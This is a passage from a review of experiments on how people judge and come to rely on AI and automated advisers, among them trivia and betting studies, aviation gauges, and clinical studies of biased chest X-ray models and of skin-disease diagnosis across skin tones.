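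This result is less secure than the first experiment's. The groups differed in how often they actually agreed with the model, so the researchers analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it at most eight times. Because they made this selection after the random assignment, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, varied how often a model agreed with people on uncertain cases and found that this had little effect on how much they relied on it. The 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. The researchers built two models that were each 66% accurate but disagreed about some defendants. For ten hard cases in a training phase, they switched between the models so that the recommendation matched the participant's own answer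 in one, five or nine cases. Participants saw the outcomes during training in only half of the conditions.

In the second phase, agreement had no clear effect on how far people followed the model. The main exception was that participants who had seen no outcomes relied on the model more on difficult cases if they had five matches rather than one, though nine matches did not increase their reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues had also told all participants that the model was well calibrated and had shown them its probabilities. This information about the model's quality may have made agreement less important to them, as the accuracy figure did in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

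These people lost almost nothing by ignoring agreement, because their first answers on the hard cases were right only 45% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives nearly the same agreement for a good model as for a poor one. But they became more confident in their own predictions when the model agreed with them. When they weren't shown outcomes, going from one match to five raised their confidence by 0.38 on a five-point scale. Agreement gave them little reason to feel surer, since their own answers were slightly less accurate than chance.

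Seeing the outcomes removed this effect and also made people rely on the model less. Among people with only one match, 76% of final answers agreed with the model's when outcomes were not shown, and 66% did when they were. The analysis measured how much people followed the model, not how often they were right, so it is unclear whether this was an improvement.

### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

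Users can question a language model and weigh its arguments, which gives them more evidence for judging its reliability. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether this helps people recognise a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

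The assistant was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

- Experiments 1 and 2 had 123 and 128 students. The fifth question was one they felt unsure about, and the assistant's final advice was right for about half of them. Students in Experiment 1 saw the right answer after each conversation, and those in Experiment 2 did not.
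- Experiment 3 had 420 students and decided at random who saw the right answers. The fifth question was the one that each student had answered most confidently and correctly, so the final advice was always wrong. Half of the groups received a bare answer from the assistant instead of a conversation.
- Experiment 4 had 263 decision-makers from an online panel, who all saw the right answers. Some had a language model as their adviser and others had another participant.

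The table shows how many people switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question, after a conversation with a language model.

| Experiment | Right answers shown | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

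People relied much more on an assistant with a good record when they saw the right answers, but the assistant's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded more students than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%), but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

Every switch in Experiment 3 was overreliance in the strict sense. But the 67% who followed an assistant with four confirmed successes had good reason to, because they had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. It is sensible for people who are wrong this often when confident to defer to an adviser who has made no errors. Doing so failed here because the researchers had made the next piece of advice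 false, much as the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions and then introduced frequent errors.

The formula explains part of the failure to learn without feedback. Each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, so q was exactly 0.5. Every assistant, good or bad, therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. Jones and colleagues point out that this may have kept students from learning in a way that people used in earlier studies, where some could judge a human adviser's quality without feedback. The experiments therefore do not show that people can never learn without feedback.

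On questions like these, though, agreement would have helped people little in judging a model even without that restriction. If people's confident answers are right 55% of the time, a 90% accurate model will agree with 54% of them and a 60% accurate model with 51%. On some questions, agreement would make the less accurate model look better. In a trial run, one of the 30 questions was answered correctly by only 19% of people. The 90% accurate model would agree with people's answers to that question 25% of the time, and the 60% accurate model 44% of the time.

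The students could partly tell true arguments from false ones. Some students in Experiment 3 were not shown the right answers. When they disagreed with the assistant in the early conversations, it persuaded 81% of them if it argued for the truth and 48% if it argued for a falsehood. When the assistant gave only its answer, without discussion, the figures were 25% and 32%, so discussion seems to have helped students spot some of the weak arguments. But the students who had resisted false claims did not become warier of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

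Participants' ratings of the assistant reflected its record somewhat better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave 3.0 to the one that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong, but followed both equally often. In Experiment 1, those who had watched the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice. People who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade, unlike the experienced mammogram readers, who were better at resisting wrong suggestions.

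Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, people sided with the language model in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had any record, and with human advisers in 50%. But a good record can raise reliance when people begin with a firm view of their own. In Experiment 3, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of students who had seen the right answers and 38% of those who had not. With at least 39 students in each group, that gap is more than two standard errors.

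People who cannot learn how good a model is may keep relying on it about as much as they did at the start. These students started out relying heavily on their assistant, while the dermatologists who kept their first verdicts in the skin-lesion study apparently started out relying little on theirs. The researchers in that study also withheld the right answers until the end. The comparison is loose, because the students had no money at stake and their assistant had been instructed to mislead them, while a clinical model's errors are accidental.

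### Errors on easy tasks

Without feedback, a user can recognise a model's error only if she knows the answer herself, so she will mostly notice errors on cases she finds easy. She may see no fault in a model that fails only on hard cases, and will think poorly of one that does well on hard cases but makes mistakes on easy ones, although the second could be more useful.

People also seem to judge errors on easy tasks more harshly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found this. In Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), people considered a model less accurate when its mistakes were on tasks described as easy rather than difficult or impossible. In *Human Learning about AI* (Raux and Dreyfuss, 2025), people gave lower estimates of an AI's accuracy after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard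 one.

It makes sense to judge human advisers more harshly for errors on easy cases than for errors on hard ones. Suppose a good doctor gets 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones wrong, and a poor doctor gets 30% and 70% wrong. The poor doctor is 15 times as likely as the good one to get an easy case wrong, but only 2.3 times as likely to get a hard case wrong. An error on an easy case is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability.

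But this inference holds only if the tasks people find harder are also harder for the model. A language model may miscount the letters in a common word and still summarise a long document well. Researchers call this uneven pattern of strengths a jagged frontier. When a model has this pattern, users may learn no more about its other work from a failure on an easy task than from a failure on a hard one.

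Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks change what people do as well as what they believe. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed before each result whether the tool would succeed, and afterwards saw a summary of its performance.

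They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. A computer drew a random price, and only if a participant's bid was at least that high did she pay that price and use the tool. Under this rule, a participant does best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to her.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They predicted that more errors would lower the bids, and the average bid did fall, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They also predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but the averages were 23 cents for easy diagrams and 25 for hard ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). The results also did not support their third prediction, that this gap would widen when there were several errors.

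The last hypothesis was that a given number of errors on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two more errors than that on hard diagrams, within a margin of five cents. It held when the researchers compared three errors on easy diagrams with five on hard ones, but narrowly missed significance for one against three (p = 0.050). Even the significant result is weak evidence that difficulty mattered. Two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents on average, so with a five-cent margin the hypothesis would be true even if difficulty had no effect.

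The bids also depended only weakly on the number of errors. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about her average winnings, should have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Actual bids fell by six cents rather than those 20. But success in the second phase also depended on the description the participant wrote, so some may have doubted their own skill more than they doubted the tool.

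This study's results may differ from those of the earlier studies because its participants knew how often the tool had failed. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, agreement stopped mattering once people knew the model's overall accuracy, and knowing the error rate may have made difficulty matter less in the same way. Another possible explanation, offered by Anthis and colleagues, is that the pattern of errors was easy to see. People may not mind a tool that fails in odd places if they can predict where. They propose testing this with errors that are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label.

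Easy errors lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The main comparison averages bids over simple and complex diagrams, so it cannot show whether participants lowered their bids only for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

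## Learning that a model is strong on some kinds of case and weak on others

The clinician in the worked example could reach 92% accuracy only by holding a separate belief about the model for each group of patients. People seem able to judge a system separately on different kinds of case, but in most experiments these judgements stay close to their overall view of it.

### Four trivia topics

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. The sets came in four rounds, each with one set on art history, one on video games, one on cities and one on maths. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right, and how many an "AI system" or another person had got right. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2 for good estimates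 of the AI's or other person's score.

The researchers built the "AI system" from a mixture of language models, which they picked topic by topic so that its scores matched those of real people. Some participants judged a strong AI and others a weak one. The weak AI answered 29% of the art questions correctly, 31% of those on cities, 52% on video games and 63% on maths. Because the scores matched, any large difference between how participants judged the AI and how they judged people must come from their beliefs.

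To work out those beliefs, Kelly and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It treats a pupil's score as the result of her ability (a) and the difficulty of the test (d), and puts the chance of a right answer at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, or about nine correct answers out of 12. The researchers applied this formula to the scores that participants guessed, so a represented the ability they believed the AI had. One version of the formula gave the AI a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each topic. The researchers held back each participant's guesses for the last four sets and tested how well each version predicted them. If participants had formed only one overall impression of the AI, the single-ability version should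 have predicted their guesses just as well.

The version with four abilities predicted participants' guesses better than the version with one. Among participants who had seen the true scores, it gave their actual guesses a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for picking one of the 13 possible scores at random. (These percentages are converted from the paper's log-likelihoods.) So participants did distinguish between topics, but accounting for this improved the predictions only a little.

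Participants who thought the AI was good at one topic also tended to think it was good at the others. This tendency was much weaker when they judged a person, although the true scores varied between topics in nearly the same way for both. Those who judged the weak AI first expected similar scores on art, video games and cities. After the first round they lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, including video games and maths, where their estimates were already too low. By the fourth round the estimates differed by topic, but far less than the true scores did.

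Participants had enough evidence to tell the weak AI's best topic from its worst, so a lack of evidence does not explain this. Before the last round, they had seen the AI's results on three sets of 12 questions per topic. The weak AI's true scores on maths and art differed by four points out of 12, and the standard error of that difference, averaged over three sets, is about 1.3 points.

Participants also overestimated the AI. Without feedback, they expected it to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback removed most of this overestimate within four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated the strong AI about 0.6 points above an equally strong person, and the weak AI about 0.2 points above an equally weak person.

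People who expect a system's abilities to be related will use its performance on one kind of question to predict its performance on another, and they seem to do this worse for AI than for people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw how an agent had done on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports some of the reasons people give for such predictions. One participant expected a right answer because the question was "just math", and another said they had changed their mind because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

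Kelly and colleagues found signs that feedback weakens this habit of judging the AI by human standards. For participants without feedback, the best-fitting version of the formula was one in which the sets they found hard would also be hard for the AI. For those with feedback, a version in which the two difficulties were unrelated fitted slightly better. Participants only made predictions and never had to decide whether to use the AI's answers, so the experiment cannot show how their beliefs would have affected their reliance on the AI.

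### Confident errors on one type of question

In an experiment by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023), participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and a confidence figure. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers had invented the questions and left out a key piece of information, so participants couldn't know the answers and had to rely on the confidence figure and their experience of the AI.

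On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A participant who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of these questions correctly. After ten ordinary questions, some groups saw a run of confident errors, which were wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. The remaining questions were ordinary.

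The table shows how groups of 27 to 39 people did after different numbers of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Judgements right, questions 41–60 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
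| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

Five errors were enough to lower bets for the rest of the session. Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared each person's bets before and after the errors, and estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. After a single error the estimated drop was half a cent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Bets did not keep falling as the number of errors increased from five to nine.

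By the last 20 questions, the people who had seen five errors were judging the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet less and so won less. The bets measure how sure people were of their own verdict on the AI, since a participant could also bet ten cents that the AI was wrong. The errors damaged people's trust in the confidence figure, which had been a very good guide until then. Before the five consecutive errors, all of which had a confidence above 55%, no answer with a confidence that high had been wrong.

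Correct answers given with low confidence reduced people's bets less than confident errors did. One group saw five correct answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%. Afterwards, they won 4.2 cents per question, only slightly more than the 4.0 cents won by the group that saw confident errors. The group that saw neither won 5.2 cents.

A further experiment tested whether distrust stays confined to the type of question that caused it. Each of its 62 participants saw a mixture of labelled trivia and maths questions, and the confident errors occurred in only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other. Some spread of distrust is reasonable, because a fault in how a system reports its confidence could well affect everything it does.

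Both this study and the trivia study found that people distinguish between types but let their view of one affect their view of the other. This study's results look like stronger evidence that people judge each type separately, but the studies differ mainly in how demanding their tests were. Kelly and colleagues compared people's estimates with four true levels of accuracy, while Dhuliawala and colleagues only checked whether bets fell further for one type than for another. By the stricter standard, the people who bet did not do well either. After the run of errors ended, the confidence figure was as good as before for both types, but participants had no way of knowing this, and their lower bets on the affected type cost them money.

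Participants also saw the evidence in different forms. In the betting game, they saw each error individually, with its type and a high confidence figure, and lost money because of it. In the trivia study, they saw a total out of 12, which varies by chance from one set to the next. Participants in the trivia study also already had expectations about what computers are good at, whereas nobody could have had firm expectations about the betting game's invented questions with missing information.

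### One faulty gauge among several

Researchers in aviation and engineering studied a version of this question before language models existed. An operator often watches several instruments, each with its own automated aid. An error by one aid may lower the operator's trust in that aid alone, which is called component-specific trust, or in all of the aids, which is called system-wide trust.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) points out, however, that the faulty aid made up half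 of this two-gauge system. It also reports that Rice and Geels obtained similar results in 2010 with four gauges and no flying task to distract people.

In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), eight gauges each had an aid. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid made people depend less on the perfect ones, even though the average reliability across all eight was 96%. The effect was larger when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed failures, perhaps because a false alarm calls for a response and so is easier to notice.

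Rice and colleagues found that distrust spread in the same way among people who only imagined a failure. In a survey of 94 Americans asked to picture a flight, those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake rated the autopilot, flaps and landing gear as less trustworthy than those who read about an uneventful flight did. In a second survey, of 120 people, a faulty fuel light in a rental car lowered trust in its brakes and steering. Neither survey measured behaviour. Because one airline maintains the whole aircraft, a fault in one part also gives passengers some reason to doubt the others.

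Other experiments, run by Lee and Moray in the 1990s and reviewed in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), found component-specific trust. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and when one began to fail, they could lose trust in it without losing trust in the others. These studies lasted several days, while most later ones took about an hour, so people may need time to tell components apart. Making the components look different was not enough in a study by Kluck and colleagues, where distrust of one drone spread to three others that differed in colour, size and wing shape.

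Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. 82 students used a simulated app to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students heard one voice for all the rooms, and the rest heard a different voice for each room. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure and named the room.

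Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100. With four voices, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 and trust in the other rooms barely changed. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. Lopez and colleagues call the one-voice result system-wide trust because ratings changed for every room when one room failed. This rise is the opposite of what happened with the gauges. The one-voice group distinguished the faulty room from the others more sharply than the four-voice group did, and their higher ratings for the other three rooms were more accurate, since those rooms never failed. Lopez and colleagues mention this interpretation but prefer their own.

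Both groups of students used the automation less in the living room, whatever they felt. They had no time pressure, and each failure was labelled with the room where it happened. Clinicians usually work in harder conditions. Gauges and rooms are easy to tell apart, but a diagnostic model has the same name and screen for every patient, so the clinician has to decide which patients belong together. According to earlier work cited by Kelly and colleagues, people also find an error boundary harder to learn when it is complex or partly random.

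### How far beliefs move

Language models now do many different jobs through one interface. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI to correct grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants did ten items per task. After each item, they saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

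Beliefs carried over from one task to the next. A participant whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict when people know the system is the same throughout, because its accuracy on grammar is at least weak evidence of its accuracy on other tasks.

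Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers' standard was this Bayesian formula:

new belief = (S × m + c) / (S + n)

Here m is the user's starting belief, c is the number of right answers in n cases, and S is the weight of the starting belief, measured in cases. A user who starts at 70% with a weight of ten cases should move to 73% after one right answer, or to 64% after one wrong answer.

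The average combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. The reports that did change moved about as far as the formula requires (a slope of 0.95, against 0.49 for all reports together). Reports were more likely to change when the result was more surprising. But Biswas and colleagues warn that selecting only the reports that changed makes people look more responsive than they are. A person's belief may also change slightly without their report changing. In the example, a right answer should raise the belief by less than three points, so a person who answers in round numbers would still report 70%.

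### Rare kinds of patient

Suppose a clinician uses a model for ten patients a week, and 5% of them are of one type. She sees one such patient every two weeks, so it takes her 40 weeks to see 20. If the model is 75% accurate for these patients, there is about a 9% chance that it will get 18 or more of the 20 right, and she would then conclude that it is at least 90% accurate for them.

She could also make the opposite mistake and reject a good model. If she follows the model for this group only when it gets at least 18 cases right, she will reject a model that is 90% accurate for the group about 32% of the time. If she lowers the threshold to 17, she will reject it only 13% of the time, but she will accept the 75% accurate model 23% of the time. To keep both risks near 5%, she would need to see roughly 65 patients of this type, which would take two and a half years.

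This assumes that she learns the right answer for every patient, that she remembers every case, and that nobody updates the model in the meantime. If she learns the answer for only half of the patients, the time doubles. She will probably form an opinion much sooner, but the first five patients, who take ten weeks to appear, are a poor guide. The 75% accurate model gets all five right 24% of the time, and the 90% accurate one makes at least one error 41% of the time.

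With so little evidence about a group, it makes sense for her to also use what she knows about the other patients. Suppose the model is 90% accurate overall, and she gives that figure a weight of ten cases when she judges the rare group. (This amounts to expecting groups to differ from the average by about nine percentage points.) If the model then gets 15 of 20 cases in the group right, the Bayesian formula implies that her estimate for the group should fall to (9 + 15) / 30 = 80%. If she moves only half as far, like the participants with the simulated AI, she will still estimate 85%. If she keeps one reputation for the whole system and counts all 400 patients from those 40 weeks together, she will estimate about 89% and won't see that the model is weaker on the rare group.

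Judging a model's accuracy in one group by its results in others is therefore not always a mistake. How much weight those other results deserve depends on how much the model's accuracy varies between groups, which a single clinician can hardly discover from her own patients. Kelly and colleagues' participants relied too much on results from other topics, given that they had 36 questions per topic. For a group with only two or three known results, relying almost entirely on other groups would be sensible. So a model's general reputation will decide how far clinicians follow it in rare groups, where they have the least evidence of its accuracy.

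A clinician who looks hard for weak groups may also find one that is only the result of chance. If her 400 patients fall into 20 types of 20 patients each, and the model is 90% accurate for every type, there is about a 59% chance that it will get 15 or fewer patients right in at least one type. She would then have recorded accuracy of 75% or worse for that type, and might warn her colleagues about it, even though the model has no weak group.

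Pooling records helps far more than paying closer attention. Fifty clinicians with the same caseload together see 25 of these patients a week, so they reach 65 in less than three weeks, provided someone records the type of patient, the prediction and the right answer each time. The reliability of a published subgroup figure also depends on how many patients it is based on. If a test set contains 400 patients and 5% are of the rare type, the figure for that type is based on 20 cases, the same number the clinician could have collected herself.

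### Studies with clinicians

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 examine whether clinicians judge a model's reliability separately for each kind of case. The recent work mostly groups results by type of user. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), which tested a model for retinal images, when the model's top prediction differed from a user's first decision, trainees changed their decision 75% of the time and experts 43%. These rates don't show whether either group followed the model more for the diseases it recognised best.

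*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) provides slightly more relevant evidence, although its participants were novices. In a cancer-diagnosis task, their diagnoses departed from the AI's recommendation much more when it was wrong (0.76 on the study's measure) than when it was right (0.14). They evidently recognised many individual errors, but they may have done so by examining each case, without any belief about which kinds of case the AI tended to get wrong.

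The chest X-ray experiment could provide better evidence, because the model's accuracy may well differ between the 15 findings. Martin combined the findings into one accuracy figure for each radiologist and patient. Analysing the same data separately for each finding would show whether radiologists gave the model more weight where it was more accurate.

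## A model that fails for one patient group, and a model of similar accuracy for all

A clinician might need years to learn from her own patients' outcomes which group a model fails for, but she might find out much sooner if she could see what the model was responding to. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in JAMA that tested this idea on hospital clinicians, using models they had deliberately made wrong for patients with a particular trait. An experiment on skin disease, published about seven weeks later, found that a model about equally accurate on light and dark skin still helped primary-care physicians more with light skin.

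### Models that mistook old age for pneumonia

Patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath) often have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and some have more than one. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged how likely each condition was in short written cases with chest X-rays.

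Each clinician read nine cases, according to The Hospitalist. The first two had no model and gave a baseline, the next six included a model's ratings, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that three of those six used a standard model and three used a biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another tended to find heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

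The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each rating and 231 to see the rating alone. A heatmap colours the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the rating. For the biased models, it marked areas unrelated to the disease, such as body fat, or bones whose low density revealed the patient's age. (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives a total of 572 participants, but the two groups add up to 457.)

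Without a model, clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The table gives their accuracy with each kind of model and the percentage-point change from that baseline.

| Model | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The loss with the biased models' ratings alone was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A model that predicts pneumonia for every 80-year-old would be expected to cause these errors of commission.

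The standard model improved diagnosis much less than the biased models worsened it. If clinicians on a ward reacted the same way to ratings without heatmaps, the model would make diagnosis worse overall once more than about 20% of its ratings were biased, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With heatmaps, the limit would be about 33%.

### Whether clinicians noticed the pattern

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians who saw the heatmaps to notice that something was wrong and stop relying on the model. The heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.2 points with the biased models, which could be due to chance, and by 1.5 points with the standard model. If many clinicians had used the heatmaps to recognise biased ratings, accuracy should have risen much more with the biased models than with the standard one.

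Accuracy alone cannot show what the clinicians noticed. Some may have ignored the heatmap, while others may have seen the odd marks and blamed a technical fault. To reject the rating, a clinician who sees colour over a collarbone needs to know only that the colour marks what influenced the rating and that bones are not evidence of pneumonia. To predict that the model will also fail for other old patients, she must also realise that it is using bone density as a sign of age. The experiment tested whether clinicians rejected the ratings, and none of the published accounts mentions asking them which patients the model got wrong.

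Clinicians without heatmaps had almost no chance of finding the pattern. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they learned the right diagnoses. Even if one of them learned that the model had been wrong for three of her six patients, and noticed that only those three were over 80, the match could be luck. A trait that three of the six patients share, but that is unrelated to the errors, has a 1 in 20 chance of matching those three exactly. If she considered ten such traits, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one matched by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰). She would need many more patients to be sure that age was the cause.

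The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether clinicians could discover a weak group over months of use. It is stronger evidence about heatmaps, because a single case with colour in the wrong place should be enough to make a clinician doubt that case's rating. Explanations also made little visible difference in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), where participants worked with models that were right for four of every five patients. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the model, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.053).

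In the JAMA experiment, 66.7% of the clinicians were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The published accounts do not show whether the other third were any less misled by the biased models. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, 62% of 941 academic physicians were concerned that AI might replicate human biases, though both the survey question and the population were different. A physician who worries about bias in general may still not know which patients a particular model gets wrong.

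### Withholding the predictions that are probably wrong

If clinicians cannot recognise a model's unreliable predictions, a hospital could try to hide those predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using the same three conditions. This time, the errors came from a working model and did not follow a planted trait such as age.

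The model made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients. The researchers used the known diagnoses to pick out 28 predictions, of which about 10% were right. Of the other 107, 91% were right. Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and 134 to see a message in place of each of those 28, which said that the model was deferring to them. The second group first had to confirm that this message expressed no opinion about the patient.

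The table covers treatment decisions for the 28 conditions with bad predictions.

| | No model | Bad prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Bad predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, about as much as the biased models had in 2023. The newer comparison is more reliable in one respect, because it covers the same difficult conditions with and without the model. In the earlier experiment, the two baseline cases may have been easier than the cases with biased ratings.

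Withholding the bad predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The clinicians had confirmed that the message was a neutral prediction, but they did not treat it as one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have taken it to mean the condition was absent. Or the conditions the model did rate may have come to mind more easily. Delayed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in these patients, so withholding a prediction can be dangerous even when the prediction is wrong.

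Clinicians who had used a decision support tool before seemed to handle withheld predictions better. Their rate of missed treatment was 35% without the model and 37% when it withheld a prediction, while the other clinicians' rate rose from 30% to 43%. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. A real system would be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold, because it would not have the diagnoses beforehand.

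### Skin disease on light and dark skin

The models in the JAMA experiment were designed to be wrong for certain patients. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) used a model whose accuracy hardly differed between groups. The researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The main analysis covers the first ten diagnoses by each of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians, all of whom had passed an attention check.

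The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. If the model's diagnosis was not on their list, they could add it, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it. They then saw the right answer. The instructions said that the model was not perfectly accurate but did not say how accurate it was.

Most photographs showed one of eight diseases, and 32% showed dark skin. On the eight diseases, the standard model was right for 58% of photographs of dark skin and 56% of photographs of light skin. Half of the physicians instead received suggestions from an artificially improved version, which was right for 82% on dark skin and 84% on light skin.

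All the physicians found the task hard because they had only a photograph and no patient history. Without the model, dermatologists included the right answer among their three diagnoses in 38% of cases, and primary-care physicians did so in 19%. Participants' overall accuracy was four percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin. The table shows how the standard model changed accuracy on the eight main diseases.

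| | Leading diagnosis right, alone | Leading diagnosis right, with model | Any listed diagnosis right, alone | Any listed diagnosis right, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care physicians | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

(The last column counts up to four diagnoses, because physicians could add the model's suggestion to their own three. When it replaced their third diagnosis instead, the figures were only a point lower.)

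Without the model, primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses were about three points more accurate on light skin than on dark. The model widened this gap by five points (p = 0.008), to about eight. Their accuracy rose by nine points on average, so the model seems to have helped with both skin tones, adding roughly 11 points on light skin and six on dark.

Groh and colleagues found no significant widening of the gap among dermatologists, but the evidence that the two professions differ is weaker than that contrast suggests. The effect on the gap differed between them by four points for leading diagnoses, which could be chance (p = 0.227), and by eight points for all listed diagnoses (p = 0.034).

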